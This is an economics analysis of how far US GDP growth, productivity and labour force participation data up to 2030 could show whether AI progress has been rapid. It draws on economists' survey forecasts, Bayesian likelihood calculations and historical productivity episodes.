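The 16.1% also includes disagreements unrelated to AI, such as how fast the workforce will grow. About two thirds of the 16.1% comes from forecasts for slow and moderate progress, but those scenarios have a combined probability of 86%, so they would contribute most of the disagreement even if economists disagreed equally about every scenario. Allowing for that, the economists' central forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points if progress is slow or moderate and 0.9 points if it is rapid. This near doubling is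 the best evidence in the survey against Cunningham, because it appears only when economists have to forecast what very capable AI would do to the economy. Some of the increase could still come from economists picturing different versions of rapid progress.

### What one growth figure would do to the odds

The calculation below shows how much a five-year growth figure released in 2030 should change the 14% probability that economists gave to the rapid scenario. It is the author's own calculation, based on the survey's figures.

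Assume that growth follows a bell curve in each case. If progress is rapid, the curve has an average of 3.3% and a standard deviation of 2.0 points. Otherwise the average is 2.4%, which is what the other two scenarios need for the unconditional forecast to come out at 2.5%, and the standard deviation is 1.4 points. For a growth figure *g*, the likelihood ratio is the height of the rapid curve divided by the height of the other:

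LR = (1.4 / 2.0) × e^[(*g* − 2.4)² / (2 × 1.4²) − (*g* − 3.3)² / (2 × 2.0²)]

If growth turns out to be 4.5%, the exponent is 1.125 − 0.18 = 0.945. Since e^0.945 is 2.57, the likelihood ratio is 0.7 × 2.57, or 1.8. The prior odds are 14 to 86, or 0.163. Multiplying them by 1.8 gives odds of 0.293, or a probability of 23%.

| Average growth | Likelihood ratio | Chance that progress was rapid |
|---|---|---|
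| 2.5% | 0.65 | 10% |
| 3.5% | 0.95 | 13% |
| 4.5% | 1.8 | 23% |
| 6.0% | 7.7 | 56% |

A reading of 3.5% would not make the rapid scenario more likely, even though it is slightly more growth than economists expect in that scenario. Economists are so unsure about growth in a rapid world that their curve for it is low and wide, covering everything from stagnation to a boom. The other curve is narrower and taller, but at 3.5% it has fallen to about the same height. Under either curve, the chance that growth lands between 3.4% and 3.6% is about 4%.

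GDP growth would have to average 5.8% for five years to bring the estimated probability of rapid AI progress to 50%. If progress is rapid, the chance of growth reaching that level is still only about 11%, so GDP data will most likely not reveal rapid progress by 2030.

Low growth doesn't settle the question either. The probability of rapid progress is lowest, at about 8.5%, when growth is around 1.5%. Below that growth rate, the formula makes rapid progress more likely again, reaching 32% if the economy shrinks by 2% a year for five years. This rise is mostly an artefact of using a wide bell curve. The economists' own 10th percentile for growth was slightly higher in the rapid scenario than in the unconditional forecast, so they don't think AI makes terrible growth more likely, although some mentioned social unrest or mass departures from work as risks of rapid progress.

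### Narrower curves and faster explosions

These results depend on how wide the curves are, and the pooled curves are probably too wide. Pooling keeps every disagreement among the economists, which the decomposition required. But Karger and colleagues warn that pooling isn't the best way to make an accurate forecast, and they cite earlier work showing that a pool of well-calibrated forecasts is itself badly calibrated.

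One alternative is to take the median of each percentile, as in the table of forecasts at the start of this section, which implies standard deviations of about 1.7 points for rapid progress and 1.0 otherwise. Another is to ignore the survey's ranges and use historical variation. Official growth figures for successive five-year blocks since 1980 range from about 1.2% a year in 2005–2009 to about 4% in 1995–1999. Their standard deviation is a little under one point, or a little over one if the blocks start in 1950. The "historical" column below uses one point for both curves.

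The last column uses the same wide curves, but with growth averaging 6% when AI progress is rapid, as it would if the explosive-growth models were right.

| Average growth | Pooled survey | Median percentiles | Historical | Explosive growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10% | 8% | 11% | 2% |
| 3.5% | 13% | 15% | 23% | 7% |
| 4.5% | 23% | 40% | 42% | 21% |
| 6.0% | 56% | 95% | 73% | 76% |

Narrower curves make very high growth much stronger evidence for the rapid scenario. Growth of 4.5% would now raise that scenario's probability from 14% to about 40%. But the two most likely results, around 2.5% and around 3.5%, still wouldn't change the odds much. With the historical spread, the scenarios' averages are 0.9 standard deviations apart, and an indicator needs a gap of about two to distinguish them. The historical spread may also be too narrow for a rapid world, because nothing since 1980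 resembles one.

If the explosive-growth models are right, ordinary GDP growth of 2.5% would nearly rule out rapid AI progress, and even 3.5% would count against it. But nobody knows whether those models are right, so a low figure could mean that AI progress was slow or that the models were wrong. If the models start with a 50% chance of being right, growth of 2.5% lowers the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 6%. Assuming progress was rapid, the same figure lowers the chance that the models are right from 50% to 19%. Someone who believed in both rapid AI progress and explosive growth could therefore keep the first belief by giving up the second, and the GDP figure alone couldn't show that this was a mistake.

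The Forecasting Research Institute has worked on another way to measure how informative a question is, which it calls conditional trees. Experts start with a long-term question and look for earlier events that would change their forecast. They then estimate how likely each event is, and what they would forecast if it did or didn't happen. A good question has an uncertain answer that would change the forecast a lot.

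On the pooled curves, there is a 16% chance that growth will average more than 4%. If it does, the probability of the rapid scenario would rise to 32%; otherwise it would fall to 11%. Learning the answer would therefore change the forecast by about 6 percentage points on average. That is about a quarter of the 24-point average change from a question that completely settled which scenario was correct, and the answer would not be available until 2030.

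### Growth in 2026, and what else moves it

The US economy was growing fast in late 2026. The government's Bureau of Economic Analysis first estimated that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% from July to September (*GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). In November it raised the estimate to 4.3% (*GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Growth had been 2.2% in the quarter before.

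A quarter like that is very weak evidence for rapid AI progress, because quarterly growth varies far more than a five-year average. A chart by Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, shows growth rising from 0.1% in early 2025 to 4% one quarter later, then falling to 0.2% by the end of the year. Outside the pandemic, the standard deviation of quarterly growth is very roughly 2.5 points. Even if the economy in the rapid scenario were already growing 0.9 points faster than in the others, a quarter at 4.3% would raise the probability of the rapid scenario only from 14% to 17%. The difference probably wouldn't be that large yet, since most of the extra growth should come near the end of the five years.

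The revision also shows how GDP figures can change without any new economic activity. The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) explains that software led the upgrade to investment, mainly because the government had revised its figures for software prices. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index. If software cost less than they had thought, the same spending bought more of it, and measured GDP rises. Growth before adjusting for inflation also rose, from 5.6% to 6.2%, so lower prices account for about a third of the revision. AI is changing costs and quality fastest in software, so errors in the software price index could easily look like an effect of AI, or hide one.

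Revising one quarter's growth by 0.9 points changes a five-year average by less than 0.05 points, because the average covers twenty quarters. Recessions matter much more. If a downturn left output in early 2030 4% lower than it would otherwise have been, average annual growth would be 0.8 points lower, which is nearly the whole gap between the rapid scenario and the others. The financial crisis had a similar effect on the 2005–2009 average.

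Immigration affects growth by changing the number of workers. The US labour force has about 167 million people. If half a million fewer immigrants joined it every year, and each would have produced as much as the average worker, growth would be about 0.3 percentage points lower. That is a third of the gap, from a policy change unrelated to AI. Productivity figures avoid most of this problem because they divide output by hours worked.

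Tariffs mainly affect the timing of measured growth. In early 2025, importers rushed to bring in goods before new tariffs took effect, which helps explain why measured growth was almost zero in one quarter and 4% in the next. Such swings mostly cancel out over five years, though tariffs can also permanently raise production costs. Economists in the survey said that trade wars, an ageing population and declining immigration could offset the gains from AI.

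### Building data centres counts as growth

AI can also raise GDP without making anybody more productive. When a company builds a data centre, the construction counts towards GDP straight away, even if the building turns out to be useless. A boom in AI investment could therefore push growth towards the figure for the rapid scenario even if AI progress is slow.

The boom is visible in the national accounts. In the first estimate for the third quarter of 2026, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026). Housing investment fell by 3.3% in the same quarter.

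But the United States imports a lot of this equipment, and GDP measures only what the country produces. Suppose a company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan. Investment and imports both rise by $30,000, and statisticians subtract imports, so US GDP doesn't change. If an American firm then earns $5,000 for installing the chip, GDP rises by $5,000.

In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and semiconductors subtracted, so the direct net contribution was close to zero. His comparison leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, most of which is domestic work, so the true contribution was probably above zero. It also includes software and computers unrelated to AI.

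Other estimates look very different, partly because they count different things:

| Estimate | Period | Effect on US growth |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | 2025 | +0.5 points from AI-related investment |
| Torsten Slok, Apollo | Recent growth, as of November 2026 | +1.3 points from AI-related investment |
| Euler, a Russian research firm | Third quarter of 2026 | −1.5 points from equipment imports |
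| Chinn | Third quarter of 2026 | About zero for computers and software, net of imports |

The IMF's figure appears in Gulf News' *IMF says AI could transform economic policy* (2026), and Slok's is in EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Euler's comes from Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026), a Russian newspaper article that concludes AI investment is holding back US growth.

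That conclusion is wrong, because the accounts subtract imported machines only to cancel out counting them as investment. Together, Chinn's result and Euler's estimate imply that computer and software investment added about 1.5 points to growth before subtracting imports. Slok's 1.3 is close to this, so it may not subtract imports either. If it is net of imports, construction would have to account for nearly all of it. According to Kommersant, Oxford Economics forecast in early 2026 that AI investment would add 0.4 points to growth, which is much closer to the IMF's estimate.

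If the net contribution is 0.4 points a year and lasts for all five years, it would cover almost half of the gap between the rapid scenario and the others. Sustaining it would be hard because growth depends on the *change* in investment. A country that spends $500 billion on data centres this year and the same amount next year gets no extra growth in the second year. For AI investment to add 0.4 points a year for five years, annual spending on its domestic part would have to rise by a total of 2% of GDP over that period. If spending levelled off in 2027, the contribution to growth would stop.

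Companies build more data centres when they expect more capable AI, and more computing power helps to produce it, so the investment boom should be somewhat larger if AI progress is rapid. But the boom is mainly evidence of what investors expect, and they can be wrong. The IMF warned in the same report of the damage an AI bust could do, especially to countries with high debt. A bust in 2028 would end the investment boom and might cause a recession. Five-year growth could then end up near the economists' forecast for slow progress even if AI systems kept improving.

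## Productivity growth and how long a change in trend takes to detect

GDP grows when more people work or when each hour of work produces more. Labour productivity, or output per hour, leaves out the first effect, so it should show the influence of AI more clearly. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expects labour productivity to grow by 2.0% a year from 2025 to 2029 in the slow scenario, 2.5% in the moderate one and 3.2% in the rapid one.

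The survey also asked about total factor productivity (TFP), which removes the contribution of extra machines and buildings. These are the median forecasts:

| Group | 2025–2029, unconditional | 2025–2029, rapid | Late 2040s, unconditional | Late 2040s, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 1.2% | 1.9% | 1.7% | 2.5% |
| Superforecasters | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.0% | 2.2% |
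| General public | 1.0% | 2.0% | 1.3% | 2.5% |

Total factor productivity grew by 0.97% a year in the five years to 2025. Economists expect only a small improvement on that unless AI progress is rapid, in which case they expect growth to rise by about one percentage point. For comparison, Karger and colleagues cite an estimate that the computer boom of the late 1990s added 0.65 points.

The economists' labour productivity forecasts don't fit well with their other answers. GDP growth is roughly growth in hours worked plus growth in output per hour. Economists expect GDP to grow 1.3 points a year faster in the rapid scenario than in the slow one, but they also expect labour force participation to end up about two points lower, which would reduce growth in hours by about 0.7 points a year. Productivity growth would then have to be 2.0 points higher, rather than the 1.2 they forecast. The forecasts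 don't have to add up, because they are medians for separate questions and the productivity question leaves out government. But if many people do stop working, productivity will separate the scenarios better than these forecasts suggest, and better than GDP.

### How the government measures productivity

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes labour productivity for the "nonfarm business sector", which is about three quarters of the economy. It divides the sector's output, taken from the GDP accounts, by hours worked. Most of the data on hours come from a monthly survey of employers, and a household survey covers the self-employed. The BLS subtracts paid leave from these hours. The first estimate usually comes out about five weeks after the quarter ends, and the second about a month later.

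Estimates of both output and hours can change after they are first published. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) first put productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025 at an annual rate of 4.9%. Two months later the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) raised this to 5.2%, because it had lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter since the spring of 2024, while the estimate of output had not changed. Together with growth in the fourth quarter, the lower hours raised average productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. This increase is a sixth of the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios.

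TFP takes more work to calculate, because the BLS also has to estimate how much capital businesses use:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth in capital) − (labour's share × growth in labour)

Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and hours by 1%, and labour receives 60% of income and capital 40%. TFP growth is then 3 − 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.8%. Labour productivity grows by 2%, of which 0.8 points come from TFP and 1.2 from more capital per hour worked. In practice, the BLS also adjusts labour for workers' education and experience.

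In principle, total factor productivity (TFP) is a better measure than the others during an AI investment boom because it counts a finished data centre as capital. If the data centre produces little, TFP falls, even though building it added to GDP. But the official figures are annual, appear months after the year ends, and depend on estimates of how fast equipment wears out, and nobody yet knows how long an AI chip stays useful.

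### How many years of data it takes

Quarterly productivity growth is very noisy. Its standard deviation has been nearly 4 points since 1947, according to *Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, 2006). Growth was above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters over that period. Because of this noise, a quarter with growth of exactly 3.2% is only about 1.05 times as likely in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

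Averaging helps, but slowly. If growth in a single year has a standard deviation of σ, the average over *n* years has a standard deviation of σ/√*n*. Suppose that growth used to be 2.0%, and that an economist will announce a change only if the average is so high that it would occur by chance 5% of the time. The average then has to exceed 2.0% by 1.645 standard deviations. For an 80% chance of passing this test, the true increase has to be another 0.842 standard deviations larger. Solving for the number of years gives

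*n* ≈ 6.2 × σ² / gap²

The result depends heavily on σ. *Learning and Shifts in Long-Run Productivity Growth* (Edge, Laubach and Williams, 2004) lists annual growth from 1990 to 2003, which has a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Part of this comes from the acceleration in the middle of the period. The standard deviation is about 1.1 when measured separately before and after the acceleration. A longer period with more recessions would probably give a higher figure, so the table also includes 1.5.

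| Scenarios to separate | Gap | σ = 1.1 | σ = 1.3 | σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow and rapid | 1.2 points | 5 years | 7 years | 10 years |
| Moderate and rapid | 0.7 points | 15 years | 21 years | 28 years |
| Slow and moderate | 0.5 points | 30 years | 42 years | 56 years |

The formula assumes that the economist knows the old growth rate exactly and the date it changed, that the change was sudden, that each year's noise is independent of the last, and that the BLS never revises its data. Most of these assumptions make detection look too easy. An economist who doesn't know the date has many chances to see a false acceleration, and so needs a stricter test. When Edge and colleagues applied a test of this kind to annual data from 1948 to 2003, the result for nonfarm business was significant only at about the 10% level, although growth had halved in the 1970s and doubled again in the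 1990s. The assumption about noise may instead make detection look too hard. If a strong year usually follows a weak one, as in a recovery from a recession, long averages are steadier than the formula implies.

Five years of data will be available in early 2030. With σ at 1.3, an average above about 3.0% would pass the test. If the true average is 3.2%, this would happen about two times in three. But it would also happen about one time in five in the moderate scenario, which economists consider more than three times as likely as the rapid one. Under the survey's probabilities, an average above 3.0% would therefore raise the chance that AI progress was rapid from 14% to about 43%.

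Even this is too generous, because the trend can change for reasons unrelated to AI. Kahn and Rich found that trend growth since the war had alternated between about 2.9% and 1.3%. Allowing for shifts of this size raises the uncertainty about a five-year average from 0.6 to 1.0 percentage points. A reading of exactly 3.2% would then be only about twice as probable in the rapid scenario as in the slow one.

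### The acceleration of the 1990s

US productivity growth slowed around 1973 and stayed low for two decades, while businesses bought millions of computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Growth picked up in about 1995 or 1996.

In 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, concluded that the official productivity figures were too low. Companies were making larger profits without raising prices much, even though wages were rising, which is hard to do unless each hour of work produces more. He therefore argued against raising interest rates.

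Most forecasters took several years longer. Edge and colleagues collected the trend estimates that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) and a panel of professional forecasters published each winter, along with the productivity data available at the time:

| Winter of | CBO's trend estimate | Forecasters' trend estimate | Previous year's growth, as first published | The same year's growth, as published in 2004 |
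|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| 1997 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.5% |
| 1998 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.9% | 1.6% |
| 1999 | 1.8% | 1.7% | 2.1% | 2.6% |
| 2000 | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 2001 | 2.7% | 2.5% | 4.4% | 2.8% |

In early 1997, the available data showed productivity growth of 0.2% in 1995 and 0.7% in 1996, which looked like a slowdown. The economist Alan Blinder estimated the trend that year at 1.1%, in line with the previous 23 years. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers still estimated it at 1.3% in early 1999, then raised its estimate to 2.0% a year later. By 2001 the Congressional Budget Office's estimate was too high, and the office cut it to 2.2% after the recession.

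It is tempting to blame the delay on bad data, but better data would not have helped much. Edge and colleagues found that a simple rule reproduces how forecasters changed their minds:

new trend estimate = old estimate + 0.115 × (latest year's growth − old estimate)

The rule moves the estimate about a ninth of the way towards each new reading, because most surprises turn out to be noise. With the data available at the time, the estimate rises from 1.3% in 1995 to 1.9% in 2000. With the corrected data of 2004, it rises only from 1.7% to 1.9% over the same period. So most of the first increase came from statisticians raising their figures, including those for years before growth accelerated. In late 1999 they changed how they measured GDP, partly by counting business software as investment. This added 0.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth for 1987–1994 but only 0.2 points for 1995–1998.

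The same rule suggests how forecasters might react to rapid AI progress. If they start with a trend estimate of 2.0% and growth is then exactly 3.2% every year, as in the rapid scenario, their estimate rises to 2.14% after one year and about 2.5% after five, which is the figure economists expect in the moderate scenario. After ten years it is still below 2.9%.

A different rule might do better but would have drawbacks. Edge and colleagues also tried one that adjusts about twice as fast. Its estimate of trend growth fell to 0.8% in 1997, just as growth was improving, and rose to 3.2% by 2004.

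### Looking beyond productivity data

Greenspan got the right answer by looking at profits and prices, and Kahn and Rich turned a similar idea into a statistical model. In the long run, pay per hour and consumer spending per hour of work should grow at the same rate as productivity, because workers and consumers eventually receive much of what the economy produces. Each series has its own short-term noise, so a common trend is easier to see in all three together than in any one of them. They had found in an earlier paper, *Tracking the new economy*, that productivity data alone could not establish that the trend had changed.

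Kahn and Rich's model assumes that the economy is always in either a high-growth or a low-growth state, and calculates the probability of each. They ran it on the data available as of each August. The probability of high growth rose clearly in 1998, and by 1999 it was close to the value they calculated with hindsight. They concluded that the model would have given a first sign of the change within a year and a conclusive one within two, well before most economists agreed that the trend had changed.

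This test was easier than the one a forecaster faces today, because Kahn and Rich designed the model after the acceleration, when they already knew that growth had moved between two rates. The model did much worse on events that happened after it was designed. Its estimate of the risk of low growth began to rise in the second half of 2005 because pay was growing slowly. The BLS then revised its pay figures upwards and the estimated risk fell again, so Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm". In November 2006 the model's estimate of the chance that the economy was in its low-growth state was less than 5%.

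In hindsight, growth had probably already slowed when the alarm was raised in 2005. *What Explains the Post-2004 U.S. Productivity Slowdown?* (Murray, 2017) reports that growth was 1.9 percentage points a year lower from 2004 to 2015 than from 1995 to 2004. That drop is larger than the difference economists expect between the slow and rapid AI scenarios. About two years after the slowdown began, the best available method still gave odds of 19 to 1 against it. The financial crisis then made it hard to tell a lasting slowdown from the effects of a recession.

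The productivity slowdown of the 1970s also took years to recognize. The Council of Economic Advisers lowered its estimate of trend productivity growth from 2.8% in 1970 to 2.4% in 1974, 2.1% in 1977 and 1.5% in 1979. According to Kahn and Rich, many economists think this delay led policymakers to set interest rates too low, which contributed to double-digit inflation.

*The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, notes how quickly economists have moved between opposite views of long-run growth. Either the trend changes often or it is hard to identify at the time. Both would make it harder to use as an indicator of AI progress.

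### The productivity J-curve

New technology can also lower measured productivity at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, after the shape of a graph that dips before it rises.

Imagine a firm with 100 employees that sells $20 million of services a year. It buys an AI system, and five employees spend the next year cleaning up old records, rewriting procedures and training their colleagues. The other 95 produce $19 million of services, so measured output per hour falls by 5%. True output is still $20 million if the five have improved the firm's organisation by, say, $1 million, but the firm didn't sell that improvement and the national accounts don't count it.

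A year later all 100 employees are back at their usual work, and the new system lets them produce $22 million of services. Measured productivity rises by 16%, because measured output goes from $19 million to $22 million with the same hours, but true output has risen by only 10%. The official figures were too low while the firm was investing and grew too fast once the investment paid off. Statisticians also overstate TFP in this second stage, because they credit the extra output to efficiency instead of to the capital they never counted.

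These uncounted investments can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting those tied to computers and software would put the level of US TFP at the end of 2017 about 16% above the official figure, although that gap built up over decades.

The error in measured growth depends on whether uncounted investment is rising or falling relative to output. Suppose businesses raise the share of all working hours spent preparing for AI from zero to 2% over four years. Measured growth would be 0.5 percentage points too low in each of those years, as large as the gap between the slow and moderate scenarios. If the share then stayed at 2%, measured growth would be about right again, though measured output would still be too low.

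Firms have more reason to reorganise when AI is improving quickly, so reorganisation could hold down measured productivity most in the rapid scenario. The gap of 1.2 points might then appear only in the 2030s, which would make the scenarios harder to tell apart before 2030.

The J-curve can also be used to explain away weak productivity growth, which one would expect both early in a major technological change and when a technology disappoints. Independent evidence of the uncounted investment would help tell these cases apart. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson infer that investment from how much investors will pay for a company beyond the value of its measured assets. But share prices in an AI boom may be too high, and the method would then count some of investors' optimism as real investment. Records of how many hours firms spend on training and reorganisation would be better evidence, but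 the national accounts don't include them.

### Productivity in 2025 and 2026

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, as output rose 3.7% and hours rose only 0.1%. Productivity was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The BLS raised its second-quarter figure from 1.4% to 2.1%.

The third-quarter figure will probably rise too, because the BLS calculated it before the government raised its estimate of GDP growth in that quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. If the estimate of hours worked stays the same, productivity growth could rise by about a percentage point, though part of that increase would come from the revised software prices.

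Longer averages are more useful:

| Period | Productivity growth per year |
|---|---|
| 2007–2019 | 1.5% |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | 2.2% |
| 2024 | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.3% |
| Year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026), an article in the Polish newspaper Parkiet about the November release. In March the figures were 3.0% and 2.2%, according to CME Group's *US: Productivity and Costs*.

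Some commentators credit AI for the faster growth. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked the strong third quarter of 2025 to heavy business investment in AI. But buying AI equipment doesn't make a company more productive until its employees use it. The increase also followed a weak period. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.1% in the second quarter and 4.9% in the third, but only 1.9% over the year to the third quarter, so output per hour must have fallen slightly over the two quarters before those.

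There is better evidence that growth has been faster for several years. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten, an economist at the data company Haver Analytics, dates the acceleration to the start of 2023 and puts growth since then at 2.7% a year. Productivity had fallen in 2022, but the growth since then is more than a recovery from that slump. The data available at the time put growth since the end of 2019 at 2.0% a year, which implies about 1.4% a year for the three years before 2023. Productivity at the end of 2022 was therefore roughly where the old 1.5% trend would have put it.

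Average productivity growth of 2.7% over 2.75 years could still be luck. If σ is 1.3, that average is 1.5 standard deviations above the old trend. A result that high would occur by chance about 6% of the time, and more often if one allows for choosing the starting date after seeing the data. Including the year to the third quarter of 2026 makes little difference.

Even if the acceleration is real, it began too early for generative AI to have started it. In January 2023, ChatGPT was two months old and few businesses had reorganised around it. The size of the increase is also hard to explain with AI. Growth of 2.7% instead of 1.5% for 2.75 years adds about 3.3% to output per hour. If people produced 25% more in each hour they used AI, they would have needed to use it for about 13% of all working hours by late 2025. Economists expect that share to reach only 8% by the beginning of 2030 in the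 slow scenario, and 24% in the rapid one. AI may explain some of the increase, but probably not most of it.

The timing since then doesn't fit an AI explanation well either. AI systems improved enormously between 2024 and 2026, yet productivity growth fell from 3.2% to 2.1%. Annual figures are noisy, so the fall may mean little, and a J-curve could hide the benefits. But anyone who takes the strong 2024 figure as evidence that AI is raising productivity should take the weaker figures since then as evidence against it.

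A cyclical explanation fits at least some of the data. Companies are slow to hire when sales rise, so their existing employees produce more at first. Hours worked grew by only 0.2% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while output grew by 2.3%. For the first year or two, the data will look the same whether firms held off hiring because of tariffs and an uncertain economy or because AI was doing the work. After that, hours will catch up and productivity growth will fall if firms were just being cautious, but hours will stay flat if AI had replaced the need for extra workers.

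The mix of workers and industries also affects productivity growth. If the economy lost 1% of its working hours, all in jobs that produce half the average per hour, output would fall by 0.5% and output per hour would rise by about 0.5%, even though no worker had become more productive. Lower immigration could have this effect if new immigrants tend to take low-paid jobs. Half a million fewer such workers a year would add about 0.15 percentage points to annual productivity growth. An expansion of technology companies, which employ few people relative to their output, would also raise the average. That increase would be an effect of the AI boom, but it wouldn't mean that AI was helping accountants or nurses get more done.

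Differences between industries could eventually help settle the dispute, since AI should raise productivity first in office work. Manufacturing productivity grew by only 0.3% a year between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2025, according to The Productivity Institute (2026), so the gains must have come from other industries. This is only weak evidence for the AI explanation, because American manufacturing productivity had been stagnant for years before generative AI.

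In 1996, Greenspan suspected hidden productivity growth because profits had grown without much inflation. The same reasoning gives little support for similar growth from AI in 2026. Labour's share of output fell to 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947, which might suggest that machines are replacing workers, but higher prices account for at least part of the fall. Labour costs per unit of output rose by 2.4% over the year, so businesses must have raised their prices by more than that for labour's share to fall.

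If productivity growth is 2.1% for 2026 as a whole, it will have to average about 3.9% a year from 2027 to 2029 to reach the rapid scenario's five-year average of 3.2%. The best three years in the data that Edge and colleagues collected, from 2001 to 2003, averaged 3.7%.

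## Labour force participation and unemployment

If AI takes over a lot of work, some people may stop working altogether, which would lower the labour force participation rate. Karger and colleagues asked for forecasts of participation at the beginning of 2030, along with unemployment and the labour share, which is the part of economic output that goes to workers. These are the economists' median forecasts and the latest readings:

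| Indicator | Slow | Unconditional | Rapid | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 61.5% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 61.8% |
| Unemployment | 5.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% |
| Unemployment, ages 20–24 | 9.0% | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% |
| Labour share | 55.0% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 53.0% |

In the moderate scenario, economists expect unemployment of 5.0% overall and 10.0% for ages 20 to 24, and a labour share of 54.0%. Dow Jones Newswires' *US-Wirtschaft baut Stellen ab* (2026) gives the November readings for participation and total unemployment, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) gives the October figure for young people.

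Participation was 62.6% in January 2025, and economists expect it to fall even if AI progress is slow. Their forecasts for slow and rapid progress differ by 2.2 percentage points, or about six million people. Participation fell by more than that in the pandemic, from 63.3% to 60.1% in two months, but most of those people returned to the labour force. In the rapid scenario, economists expect participation to keep falling, to 55.0% in 2050.

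The economists' median forecast of 59.3% for the rapid scenario is less robust than it appears. It was 60.0% before Karger and colleagues reweighted the sample by experience and region. It was also 60% in a separate set of questions about government policy, where the economists were asked to assume that none of six proposed policies was in force. The 0.7-point difference is about a third of the gap between the slow and rapid forecasts.

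### Why participation is the main measure

The unemployment rate counts people as unemployed only if they are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. Someone who loses her job to an AI system therefore raises unemployment only until she gives up looking. Participation then falls and stays down. Karger and colleagues chose participation as their main measure partly because it captures such exits. It also varies less than unemployment over the business cycle.

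Unemployment can fall because people leave the labour force rather than find jobs. In June 2026, the number of unemployed people fell by 213,000, but the labour force shrank by 720,000, according to the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reports that employers cut 6,000 jobs that November, yet unemployment fell because about 178,000 people left the workforce.

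The participation rate can miss other kinds of harm. Anyone who did any paid work in the survey week counts as employed, so the rate doesn't change when a bookkeeper's hours fall from forty to five or when a programmer takes a job at half the pay.

### Why theory doesn't settle the effect

In economic theory, AI could either raise or lower employment in the short run. If an AI system drafts a law firm's contracts, the firm needs fewer hours for each contract. But contracts also become cheaper, so clients may order more of them, and the firm may need more lawyers to negotiate the terms. The net effect on employment depends on how much extra work clients want. In the standard models that Karger and colleagues cite, technology has no lasting effect on employment, because people eventually move to other work. That is less reassuring for the rapid scenario, in which AI and robots could do much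 of the other work too.

People also choose whether to work. Higher wages encourage some to take a job and allow others to retire early. Someone who retires at 58 because an AI boom doubled her savings lowers participation as much as a paralegal who has given up looking for work.

Government policy could affect participation as much as AI could. Economists in the survey estimated that paying every adult $1,000 a month would lower participation in 2030 by about two percentage points, whether or not AI progress was rapid. They expected a federal job guarantee to raise it by one or two points. Many respondents thought rapid progress would make such policies more likely in the long term, so participation might fall by much more than forecast, or hardly at all.

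AI can also create jobs before it removes any. Rainey credits heavy AI investment with helping manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026. Factories hire these workers during the building boom, but the systems they help build may not replace other workers until years later.

### What a reading of 59% would tell you

Knowing which scenario came true would remove only 3.2% of the variance in the economists' pooled forecast of participation, compared with 5.1% for GDP growth. The pooled forecast has a standard deviation of 4.0 percentage points. In the rapid scenario, its 10th and 90th percentiles are 53.1% and 64.4%, a range that runs from a large fall in participation to a small rise.

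The method from the GDP section shows what this means for a single reading. Suppose participation follows a bell curve centred on 59.3% if AI progress is rapid and on 61.3% otherwise, which makes the overall average 61.0%. If both curves have a standard deviation of 4 points, a reading of 59% has a likelihood ratio of

e^[((59 − 61.3)² − (59 − 59.3)²) / (2 × 4²)] = e^(5.2/32) ≈ 1.2

This raises the probability of rapid progress from 14% to 16%. A wider curve for the rapid scenario would cancel even this small increase.

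Past data suggest a much narrower spread. Measured from January to January, the largest five-year rise in participation since 1980 was about 2.1 points, in the late 1980s, when more women were taking jobs. The largest fall was about 1.9 points, after 2010, when many baby boomers were retiring. The standard deviation of all the five-year changes is about 1.2 points. With that spread, the same reading of 59% has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability of rapid progress to 50%.

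The last column below uses the historical spread for slow and moderate progress and the survey's 4 points for rapid progress.

| Participation in early 2030 | Survey spread | Historical spread | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61.5% | 12% | 3% | 4% |
| 60.5% | 14% | 11% | 6% |
| 59.0% | 16% | 50% | 23% |
| 58.0% | 18% | 80% | 67% |

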